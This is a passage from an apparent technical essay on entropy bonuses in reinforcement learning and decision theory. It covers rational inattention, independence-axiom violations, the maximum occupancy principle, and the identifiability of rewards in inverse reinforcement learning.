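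Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed the idea in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013). The agent starts with a default policy b, which is what it would do without thinking. Deliberation changes b into a new policy π, and the objective subtracts α from the expected reward for each nat of KL divergence between them. This is the KL penalty from the previous section, with the default as the base distribution. The optimal policy is a softmax weighted by the default, with π(a) proportional to b(a)exp(r(a)/α). The temperature α is now the amount of reward deducted for each nat of information processing.

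When the default is an even choice, the earlier table applies unchanged. At α = 1, always choosing the better action would raise the reward from 0.5 to 1, but the penalty for deliberation would be 0.693. Choosing it 73.1% of the time reduces the penalty to 0.111 and leaves a net reward of 0.620. The worst-case reward equals this net reward, so an observer can't tell from the agent's choices here whether it is hedging or saving effort.

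On this account, the agent doesn't want to be random. It would always take the better action if deliberation took no effort, and it accepts mistakes because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth. If its default is a habit of taking the better action 95% of the time, deliberation raises this to 98.1% at α = 1. If its habit is always to take the same action, it never randomises at any temperature, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus would.

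This also makes more sense of the agent's choice in the two-step task described earlier. At α = 1, the agent preferred the right, where both actions gave 0, to the left, where one gave 0.5 and the other −10. If deliberation reduces the agent's reward, it is avoiding the left because choosing the better action there would gain it only 0.5 and lose it 0.693 in deliberation.

Sometimes the agent has a fixed capacity for processing information instead of a penalty on each nat it processes. If its capacity is 0.1 nats, it chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 as if α were 1.06, and between rewards of 10 and 0 as if α were 10.6. In both cases it takes the better action 72% of the time. As with a target entropy, the unit of reward doesn't affect the agent's choices, and α is the extra reward per nat from a small increase in capacity.

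### Rational inattention

Ortega and Braun's model takes the default as given. In economics, Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention derives the default from what the agent already believes. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, uses the theory to derive the logit rule, which is the economists' name for choice by softmax.

Their agent doesn't know the options' values v and decides how much to find out about them. It pays α per nat of mutual information between the values and its choice, which measures how closely the choice follows the values. Information that would never change the choice is wasted, so the agent can be described by the probability P(i|v) of choosing option i when the values are v. Let b(i) be the average of P(i|v) over the agent's beliefs about v. The mutual information is the average of KL(P(·|v)‖b), so the agent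 faces Ortega and Braun's problem for each v, and the solution is

P(i|v) = b(i)exp(v_i/α) / Σ_j b(j)exp(v_j/α)

The agent also chooses b, because b depends on its whole plan for gathering information. If the options look alike beforehand, b is uniform and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax.

When the options don't look alike, the agent may stop randomising. Suppose that with probability 0.9, option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives 0, and that otherwise the rewards are reversed. At α = 1, the agent gathers no information and always takes A, as it does whenever the probability that A is better exceeds 73.1%. A MaxEnt agent that knows only the expected rewards, 0.9 and 0.1, takes A 69% of the time at the same temperature.

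Rational inattention also avoids the problem with duplicated actions. Matějka and McKay show that adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the total probability of choosing that option or its copy. The copy provides no new information about values, so the agent has no reason to treat it as a separate possibility. Mohammadpour and colleagues needed a designer to specify a base distribution, whereas here it follows from the agent's beliefs and the cost of information.

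This explanation still applies after training as long as getting information still takes effort when the agent acts. That is plausible for a person glancing at a shelf of products, but it describes soft actor-critic poorly, because the critic has already estimated the values of the actions before the entropy bonus makes the policy random. The trained network does the same arithmetic whether its policy is random or nearly deterministic, so α doesn't measure any saving in computation.

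### Help during training

Most users of MaxEnt algorithms want the entropy bonus because it helps the agent learn. If that is its only purpose, α should shrink to zero as training goes on. Eysenbach and Levine doubt the usual version of this argument, that the bonus helps the agent explore. An agent can learn a random policy without an entropy bonus, and many papers on MaxEnt report results for a deterministic version of the trained policy, which suggests that the researchers did not want the final policy to be random.

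A fixed α also suits exploration badly, because it doesn't reflect what the agent still has to learn, as the temperatures in VAPOR do.

Entropy can help even when there is nothing to explore. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, and θ is the log odds of the better action, so that its probability p is 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). An algorithm that adjusts θ to increase expected reward plus αH follows the gradient

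p(1 − p)(1 − αθ)

If the agent starts out almost certain of the wrong action, learning is slow because p(1 − p) is tiny. θ is then negative, so the entropy bonus makes the gradient larger. At p = 0.001, the gradient with α = 1 is 7.9 times as large as with no bonus. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 in very small steps takes about 1,013 units of training time without the bonus and 154 with it. The calculation uses the exact gradient, so the agent doesn't need to discover anything by trial and error.

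The bonus speeds up learning but also stops it too early. The gradient reaches zero at θ = 1/α, so at α = 1 the agent never chooses the better action more than 73.1% of the time. Lowering α once the agent has corrected its mistake removes this limit.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) studied larger problems in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They found that learning a policy can be difficult even with exact gradients, because of the shape of the objective. In some environments, but not all, policies with more entropy made the objective smoother, which connected separate local optima and allowed larger learning steps. A designer therefore can't assume that more entropy will make a given task easier.

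Eysenbach and Levine object that a smoother problem may have the wrong solution. This is a good argument against a large fixed α, but not against one that shrinks to zero, because the limit on lost reward given earlier is proportional to α. But reducing α too early can leave the agent stuck, as happened when Haarnoja and colleagues used large rewards on the ant task.

The algorithm in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) follows this logic by lowering its target entropy during training. Standard soft actor-critic keeps its target fixed, so it never removes the randomness that helped it learn.

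People training language models often try to keep entropy from falling too soon. The results of Jin and colleagues support doing this while a model is still learning, but they don't settle how random the finished model should be. That depends on whether a user wants one answer or many different attempts.

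## Can randomness be a final goal?

An agent that randomises to hedge, to save effort or to learn faster uses randomness as a means. A designer could instead want random behaviour as a final goal. Standard decision theory cannot represent this goal unless the description of an outcome includes how the agent chose it.

### Why expected utility never favours a mixture

Let p and q be two lotteries and λ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture λp + (1 − λ)q gives the agent p with probability λ and q otherwise. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so

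EU(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λEU(p) + (1 − λ)EU(q)

A mixture's value is an average of its components' values, so a mixture is never better than its best component. If p and q are equally good, the agent may toss a coin to choose between them, but it won't give up anything in order to randomize.

The linearity comes from the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change their order. An entropy bonus violates this axiom because entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than they have on average. Suppose actions x and y each give a reward of 6 and lead to different outcomes. At α = 1, an agent with an entropy bonus values taking either action for certain at 6, so it is indifferent between them. By independence, it should remain indifferent when an equal part of y is mixed into each, which turns x into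 an even toss between x and y and leaves y unchanged. But the agent values the toss at 6 + ln 2 ≈ 6.69, so it strictly prefers the toss to y.

The entropy bonus violates only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, independence. The objective gives every lottery a number, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy the continuity axiom, because entropy changes continuously with the probabilities.

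### A reward that depends on the policy

One might try to restore expected utility by moving the bonus into the reward, so that a MaxEnt agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)

This augmented reward isn't a utility function over outcomes, because it depends on how likely the agent was to take an action, even when the action's consequences are the same. At α = 1, an action with a reward of 6 has an augmented reward of 6 if the agent was certain to take it, 6.69 if the probability was one half, and 10.61 if it was 1%.

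If the augmented rewards are fixed in advance, an agent has no reason to randomise. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1, the augmented reward under the optimal policy is 1.313 for both actions. An agent that maximised these fixed values would be indifferent between all policies, including deterministic ones. The entropy bonus gives a reason to randomise only if the augmented reward changes with the policy.

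### Rankings that no reward function can produce

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves a general version of this point. It compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. An environment has finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. An objective ranks all the stationary policies in an environment, which are the policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. One way of specifying objectives can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

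Regularised objectives have the form

J(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t (R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) − αF[π(·|s_t)])]

where F is any function of the action probabilities and α is any real number. If F is entropy, a positive α penalises randomness here and a negative α rewards it.

The proof needs only one choice between two actions, A and B, which lead to different trajectories with the same total reward. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each trajectory. A policy that takes A with probability p has the expected value

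pf(A) + (1 − p)f(B)

which lies between f(A) and f(B). If the two deterministic policies rank equally, then f(A) = f(B) and every mixture ranks equally with them. An entropy penalty instead puts every mixture below the two deterministic policies, and an entropy bonus puts every mixture above them. (Subramani and colleagues use the penalty, but the argument is the same with the sign reversed.)

No function of trajectories can produce either ranking. This rules out both Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition, and rewards that depend on the agent's history, so a more elaborate reward function can't solve the problem.

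Subramani and colleagues also prove that any two policies with the same distribution over trajectories get the same regularised value. An entropy bonus is thus a preference about that distribution. A complete record of one run doesn't determine the agent's bonus for that run, because the bonus depends on the probabilities of actions the agent could have taken instead.

Regularised objectives also can't express some goals. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions, and either action takes the agent to the other state. The agent is equally likely to start in either. A designer wants it to use a different action in each state, but doesn't mind which action it uses in which state. No regularised objective can rank the four deterministic policies this way, because it scores each state separately. If the second action is better in one state, it is better there whatever the agent does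 in the other. A reward that depends on the previous action can express the designer's goal. An entropy bonus therefore doesn't reward variety as such, and an agent that alternates strictly between two actions earns no bonus.

These theorems concern whole rankings of policies, but a designer may care only about the best policy. A Markov reward can make a random policy optimal only if all the actions it uses are equally good, in which case some deterministic policy does just as well. The impossibility results also hold for policies that depend on history, but some of the other comparisons do not. Subramani and colleagues don't assess which objectives are practical to optimise, and they accept that the extra rankings may be of little value to someone who thinks preferences should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The proof shows that an entropy bonus expresses a different kind of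 preference from a reward function, but not whether that preference is reasonable.

### A parent with one treat

Some preferences for randomness seem reasonable. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Benjamin loses the toss and demands another, reminding his mother that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, telling him that he had his chance.

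Benjamin's demand mimics a standard argument for independence, that an agent who violates the axiom will make a plan and then want to abandon it. Machina replies that this argument assumes a risk stops mattering once it is over. The mother cares that Benjamin had a fair chance, and losing doesn't change the fact that he had one, so she has no reason to change her plan.

A defender of expected utility can account for the mother's preference for a coin toss by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are then different outcomes. If the first has a utility of 1 and the second 0.8, and the same values apply to Benjamin, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 1 and picking a child has 0.8. The mother's preference then satisfies every axiom, and an expected-utility maximiser can value randomness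 as part of the outcome.

This reply can also protect almost any preference from criticism. If every difference in procedure creates a new outcome, independence no longer rules anything out. The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness plausibly passes that test, since Benjamin has a complaint if his mother simply picks his sister. To defend an entropy bonus this way, someone would have to explain why an action is better for having been unlikely.

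The redescription also fits awkwardly with the theorem it is meant to save. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent can rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that is certain to yield "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss". That lottery is impossible, because a toss that Abigail was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

Fairness doesn't lead to an entropy bonus in any case, because Machina's mother wants one fair toss between her two children and has no interest in being unpredictable in general. Suppose she could also throw the treat away, with a reward of 0 for that and 1 for giving it to either child. At α = 1, a MaxEnt mother throws it away 15.5% of the time. If she can also decide after each toss whether to toss again, with no discounting or penalty for delay, she collects a new bonus for each decision. Her total bonus then grows without limit as the chance of handing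 over the treat at each decision shrinks towards zero.

### Axioms for a taste for randomising

Another reply gives up independence and asks what consistency remains. Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki answer this for single choices in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015). Their agent chooses a probability p(x) for each available option x to maximise

Σ_x u(x)p(x) − Σ_x c(p(x))

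where c is a strictly convex function. Choosing c(p) = αp ln p gives expected utility plus an entropy bonus. When the agent uses every option, the marginal value u(x) − c′(p(x)) must be the same for all of them, so any two options satisfy

c′(p(x)) − c′(p(y)) = u(x) − u(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what else is available. Fudenberg and colleagues turn this into a condition on observable choices. The psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed that the ratio p(x)/p(y) should stay the same when other options are added or removed, and an entropy bonus has this effect. The general condition requires a constant ratio only after some increasing function has transformed the probabilities. Their second condition extends the requirement in ordinary choice theory that preferences should not be circular.

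People's choices can violate these conditions. If someone chooses x more often than y when only those two are available, but y more often than x when z is added, no function c can explain the choices. So a taste for randomising can be as orderly and testable as an ordinary utility function.

The theory doesn't single out entropy. With c(p) = p²/2, an agent takes the better of two actions 75% of the time when their rewards are 1 and 0.5, but always takes it when the rewards are 1 and 0. An entropy bonus instead gives every action with a finite reward a nonzero probability. A designer who values randomness for its own sake still has to explain why entropy is the right measure of it.

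The axioms also don't establish that the agent values randomness at all. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the same choices can come from an agent that is unsure of its own utility function and dislikes unknown odds. That agent randomises as a hedge, much like the MaxEnt agent whose rewards an adversary can alter.

### People who choose to randomise

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva looked for deliberate randomising in an experiment with 80 people. Participants chose between lotteries and saw the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier studies, so people might have forgotten their previous answers. In the new part, the same question appeared three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance.

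Payment depended on a randomly selected answer, so anyone who gave different answers to the same question was in effect choosing a lottery between the two options. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% of participants did this at least once. Forgetting can't explain that, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within a few seconds. They did it mostly on questions where neither option was clearly better.

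Mixed answers are compatible with expected utility if a participant is exactly indifferent between the options, because mixing then loses nothing. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also offered a coin toss between the options for a small fee. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money would never pay this fee, but a minority of participants did.

The experiment is good evidence that some people prefer a mixture to either of its components, but much weaker evidence that they want randomness for its own sake. People may toss a coin because they can't decide, because they want to avoid blaming themselves, or because they are hedging between two views of which option is better. Participants randomized mostly on hard questions, which fits all of these explanations. It also fits an entropy bonus, which produces the most randomness when options are nearly equal. Even if some people do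 want randomness for its own sake, that would not show that the preference is rational, since people also violate independence in ways that many of them regret when someone points it out.

### Randomness as the only goal

The maximum occupancy principle removes reward altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Food and other rewards matter only because an agent needs them to keep moving. The return from a trajectory τ is

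R(τ) = −Σ_t γ^t ln(π(a_t|s_t)^α p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)^β)

so the agent gains more from unlikely actions and unlikely transitions. The weight α is positive and β is zero or positive. Averaging over trajectories gives the discounted sum of α times the entropy of the action and β times the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action. The optimal value satisfies

V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp((βH(S′|s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/α)

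where H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. This is the soft Bellman equation with βH(S′|s, a) in place of reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that it has a unique solution and that repeated updating converges to it. An agent that follows the solution has no reason to abandon its plan later, since the plan is already optimal from every state it can reach. An agent can therefore violate independence and still be consistent over time.

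Multiplying α and β by the same positive number scales every value by that number and leaves the policy unchanged, so only the discount factor and the ratio β/α matter. If β is zero, the temperature α has no effect on behaviour, because the agent has no reward to give up for entropy.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the entropy formula from three conditions. Less probable paths should be worth more to visit, a path's worth should vary smoothly with its probability, and the expected worth of a path should be the sum of the expected worths of its parts. Only a weighted path entropy satisfies all three. For example, a path of two steps, each with probability ½, is worth −ln ¼, which is twice −ln ½, the worth of each step. But the first condition assumes that unlikely paths are worth more, so the derivation shows how to measure the occupation of path space without giving a reason to want to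 occupy it.

### Behaviour without reward

The simulations show how much behavior this single goal can produce. In one, an agent lives in a grid of four rooms with a small food source in a corner of each. It has up to nine moves, including staying still, loses one unit of energy per step, and dies when its energy runs out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, and compared the agent with two others over up to 50,000 steps. One sought food as a reward and took occasional random moves, at a rate chosen to match the first agent's survival. The other moved entirely at random.

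The random walker died before seeing much of the grid. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time around one food source. The maximum-occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms, and it visited every square unless each meal was small. When its energy was low, it headed for food with almost no variation. An agent with randomness as its final goal therefore behaved almost deterministically whenever random moves would have killed it.

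Other simulations produced behaviour that looks playful or purposeful. A pole on a cart swung about in a way that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing, a prey animal played hide-and-seek with a predator, and an agent with a pet showed a simple form of altruism.

The agent avoids death because a dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so it earns no more entropy. With five actions at every step, α = 1, β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, a safe life is worth ln 5/0.01, or 161 nats, and death is worth zero. Entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so being alive is never worth less than being dead. To avoid death, an agent with an ordinary reward function needs an explicit penalty for dying or a reward for something that requires being alive.

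### A comparison with active inference

Active inference can also produce survival and exploration, but the modeller has to specify what the agent prefers. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (September 2026) compared the two approaches in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*. Their agents live on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent can see whether a source has food only when standing on it. Each agent tracks the probability that each source has food.

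The active-inference agent prefers all combinations of position and energy equally, except that it assigns zero energy a probability of one in a million. Its policy precision κ controls how randomly it acts. At κ = 10, it lived for 4,883 steps on average and spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. At κ = 0.5, it moved around most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps.

The fairest comparison is at κ = 0.8, where the two agents had similar lifespans and similarly random policies.

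| Behaviour | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The maximum-occupancy agent went back and forth more often than the active-inference agent did at any precision. This is probably because the maximum-occupancy agent counts the entropy of its future choices, so it values having the energy and space to move freely. The active-inference agent's randomness, like one-step regularisation, adds nothing to the value of later states.

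The active-inference agent also has a reason to stay near food even when it has plenty of energy. All the hidden information is at the food sources, so standing on one reduces the ambiguity term by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per step. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that the agent would explore more widely if the uncertainty were spread over the environment. The result therefore shows how two goals differ in one small world. A modeller who wanted the agent to live as long as possible would choose active inference with a high precision.

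The penalty for dying also affects the comparison. For the active-inference agent, a preference of one in a million implies a total penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, because it let the agent both survive and explore. With the full penalty, the agent became much more cautious, lived longer and covered less of the grid. The full penalty could also change the precision that matches the other agent's lifespan and the percentages in the table.

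### Who chooses the actions and the weights?

Under the maximum occupancy principle, the modeller still makes choices that have the same effect as preferences and tuning, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote emphasise that the principle needs neither. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the agent's goal-directed behaviour depends on a "survival instinct" hidden in how the modeller divides the system into actions and states.

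If the modeller gave a dead agent five actions that all left it dead, death would also be worth 161 nats and the agent would no longer avoid it. A defender can answer that death does take away an animal's options, so a model that gives a corpse five actions would be a bad one. This is a fair answer to Kiefer about death, but the number of actions also matters while the agent is alive.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms that it can never leave. One room has five actions, and the other has the same five plus a second button for one of them. At a discount factor of 0.99 and with β = 0, the extra button is worth ln(6/5)/0.01, or 18.2 times α, over the agent's lifetime. The agent chooses the second room with odds of about 69 million to one, although the extra button makes nothing new possible. Lowering α doesn't change these odds, because it scales down everything the agent values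 by the same factor. For MaxEnt agents, a large enough real reward can outweigh a duplicated action, but this agent has no reward.

An animal's body limits what it can do, but a modeller still has to decide whether two slightly different movements count as one action or two. Splitting every action in two adds the same amount of entropy to each time step the agent is alive, so it mainly makes death worse by comparison. Splitting only the actions available in one place makes going there more rewarding for the agent.

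The usual way to handle duplicated actions is to replace entropy with a KL penalty for departing from a default policy, but that would remove the goal itself. If β is zero, the best possible score is zero, and the agent gets it by following the default everywhere, so life and death have the same value. With a uniform default, the agent in the four rooms would become the random walker that soon died. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject this version because it gives the agent no preference for states with more actions, the preference they want to explain.

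Empowerment, another theory of behaviour without reward, measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. Like the mutual-information bonus for MaxEnt agents, it doesn't change when an action is duplicated. But an agent that maximises empowerment seeks the ability to bring about different results, which it can have without acting randomly. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's experiment, the empowerment agent stayed near one food source, though it planned only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

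The agent's preferences also depend on the weight β. Suppose one room has four actions with predictable results, and another has two actions that each send the agent to one of four squares at random. The agent earns α ln 4 per step in the first room and α ln 2 + β ln 4 in the second, so it prefers the first when β is less than half of α and the second when β is more. The three conditions behind the principle don't determine the ratio of β to α. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent moved at random whatever it did, agents with a positive β either sought out that room or avoided it, depending on the discount factor.

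## Can an observer tell a taste for randomness from noise?

An agent that sometimes takes the worse of two actions may want to be random, may be making mistakes, or may have reasons that an observer can't see. All three can produce the same softmax probabilities. Some experiments can tell them apart, but the observer first has to know what the actions are worth to the agent.

### Reading rewards from choices

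Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. For a MaxEnt agent, the softmax policy implies

α ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

After watching enough choices, an observer can estimate the two probabilities but not α. If the agent chooses a over b 73.1% of the time, the observer learns only that the two values differ by α.

Even an observer who knows α can't recover the rewards from one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a policy π is optimal for every reward function of the form

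r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the soft value. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the ten values of v are free.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = α ln π, the reward function of an agent with no reason to look ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. It can still predict the wrong behaviour when actions lead to different states than they did before.

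### Adding environments

A second environment can separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. Suppose action a leads to room X and action b leads to room Y. Each room gives a reward and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The agent chooses a 73.1% of the time, so the log odds of a over b are 1. It may prefer action a itself, or room X.

The observer then swaps the rooms, and the agent chooses action a 55.0% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.2. The swap reverses the sign of the room preference's contribution to the log odds but leaves the action preference's contribution unchanged. Therefore a must be worth 0.6α more than b, and X must be worth 0.4α more than Y.

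Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the whole reward function, up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to more than two environments. Cao and colleagues assume that the temperature α is known. Without that assumption, observing more environments can't determine the scale of the rewards, because scaling the rewards and the temperature together changes no policy in any environment. In the example, the rewards could be 0.6 and 0.4 at α = 1 or 6 and 4 at α = 10.

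Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by Amin and Singh, which studies agents without an entropy bonus and recovers their rewards only up to a scale and a shift. The same ambiguity applies to MaxEnt agents when α is unknown. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) deals with it by setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

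Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. This determines v for any given α, but doesn't determine α. To measure α, the observer needs to know a difference in reward that affects the agent's choices, such as getting a pound rather than nothing. The temperature is then in pounds per nat. Without a known difference, an observer who sees someone's choices become more erratic can't tell whether the person cares less about the outcomes or has become noisier.

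### What randomness reveals

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its rewards than one that always takes the better action. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time. If its choices follow the softmax, the reward gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. If the agent always chose A over B and B over C, an observer would learn only the order and would have to offer it lotteries to learn more.

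Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for people who compare trajectories. They caution that the result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If someone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, however large the gap in value between the options, their choices reveal only how they rank the options. The theorem also assumes that the temperature is known. Without it, the noise reveals the ratios between gaps but not their absolute size.

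A further ambiguity arises when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y have the same average as a reward of 1 for reaching either, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the probability of X rises to 90%, the action is worth 1.8 under the first reward function and 1 under the second.

### Assuming the wrong temperature

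Suppose an agent has rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1, and an observer assumes α = 2. The observer infers rewards of 2 and 0, which rank all policies by expected reward in the same order as the true rewards do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors with a distance that ignores scale and equals zero when two reward functions rank all policies identically, so any wrong temperature is harmless by this measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that one common model of noisy choice still gives the right order when the true temperature varies with the agent's reward function.

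Other mistakes are more serious. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference using the correct model of an irrational person with inference that always assumes softmax choice with an inverse temperature of 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a better one further away. Under the softmax model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as good.

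A wrong temperature does matter when the observer combines rewards from different people. Suppose Ann and Ben want opposite things, and each would pay a pound to get their way. Ann's temperature is 1 pound per nat and Ben's is 0.5, so Ann chooses what she wants 73.1% of the time and Ben 88.1%. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 pound per nat for both concludes that Ben cares twice as much as Ann.

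The same error can occur within one agent if its temperature differs between states. Suppose a mistake loses 1 unit of reward in a state where α is 1, and 0.8 units in a state where α is 0.5. An observer who assumes α = 1 in both states infers losses of 1 and 1.6. If only one of the two choices could be made safe, the observer would wrongly protect the second, where a mistake loses less.

### A test with two rooms

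An agent can enter a room with one action worth 1 or a room with four actions worth 0.5 each. An agent that merely makes mistakes values the rooms at 1 and 0.5, because it gains nothing from having three more ways to earn 0.5. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 values the second room at 0.5 + ln 4, or 1.89, and would give up as much as 0.89 units of reward to enter it instead of the first.

Suppose both agents choose between rooms by applying a softmax to these values. The error-making agent is then what Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational. It applies the softmax to values calculated as though all its later choices will be perfect.

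| Agent | Value of the one-action room | Value of the four-action room | Probability of entering the four-action room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors, α = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 37.8% |
| MaxEnt, α = 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 70.8% |
| MaxEnt, α = 0.265 | 1 | 0.87 | 37.8% |

The last row shows why the observer has to measure the temperature separately. A MaxEnt agent with a low temperature enters the four-action room exactly as often as the error-making agent. A choice between rewards of 1 and 0 distinguishes them, since the error-making agent takes the better action 73.1% of the time and the MaxEnt agent 97.8%. Once the observer knows the temperature, the two explanations make different predictions about the rooms. At α = 1 the predictions differ by 33 percentage points, and 100 trials would estimate the probability with a standard error of about 5 points.

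The test also works only if the observer knows the rewards. Otherwise, both models can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, because the observer can explain a preference for the four-action room by supposing that its actions have higher rewards.

Another test is to add a bad option, such as an action worth 0 in a room whose only other action is worth 1. At α = 1, a MaxEnt agent's value for the room rises from 1 to 1.31. An agent that makes errors without anticipating them still values the room at 1. An agent that knows it will choose the worse action 26.9% of the time values the room at 0.73, and would give up some reward to have that action removed.

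People sometimes avoid large menus. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), a paper on how travellers choose routes, calls the standard softmax model "choice-loving" because its travellers always welcome another option. Following Drew Fudenberg and Tomasz Strzalecki, it adds a parameter that penalises places with many onward links. For the rooms at α = 1, the penalty on a room with n actions is this parameter times ln n. When the parameter is 1, the four-action room is worth 0.5 again. An agent with an entropy term in its objective can therefore value the rooms as the error-making agent does, if the objective also penalises the number of options. This combination is the same as measuring entropy against a uniform base, as in the KL penalty described earlier.

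### Tastes the observer can't see

An agent that values the four-action room at 1.89 may still have no interest in randomness. It may expect to want a particular one of the four actions when it gets there, without yet knowing which, much as a diner might prefer a restaurant with four decent dishes to one with a single better dish.

Daniel McFadden developed this idea for single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In their models, each action a has a taste shock ε(a) that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so its choice isn't random from its own point of view. The choices look random to the observer because the unseen shocks vary.

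The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest value in a sample. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows why this leads to a log-sum. At a scale of 1, the probability that Q(s, a) + ε(a) is below x is exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))). Multiplying these probabilities over all actions gives the probability that even the best action is below x:

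exp(−exp(−x) Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)))

The value of the best action, including its shock, follows another Gumbel distribution, shifted by ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). An unshifted Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577, so if the modeller subtracts 0.577 from every shock to make it average zero, the expected value of the best action equals the soft value at α = 1. The probability that a given action is best is given by the softmax of the Q-values.

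In the four-action room, the best of four shocks averages ln 4, or 1.39, which raises the room's value from 0.5 to 1.89. In the one-action room, the agent gets only one shock, which averages zero. If the agent also has a taste shock for each room, it enters the four-action room 70.8% of the time, as the MaxEnt agent does.

This model also explains why a MaxEnt agent's augmented reward includes a larger bonus for unlikely actions, which at α = 1 is −ln π(a|s). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a formula for the average shock of an action when the agent chooses it, and with centred shocks this average is also −ln π(a|s). The average is larger for an unlikely action because the agent chooses that action only when its shock is unusually large, not because being unlikely makes the action better.

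Rawat and Rust describe the entropy term in these models as the average of the rewards that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. They contrast this with treating entropy as a direct preference for mixed strategies, and find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own policy.

### When the two models match exactly

The taste-shock agent and the MaxEnt agent have the same choice probabilities and soft values in every state under the following conditions.

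- Each available action has its own shock, which adds to its reward.
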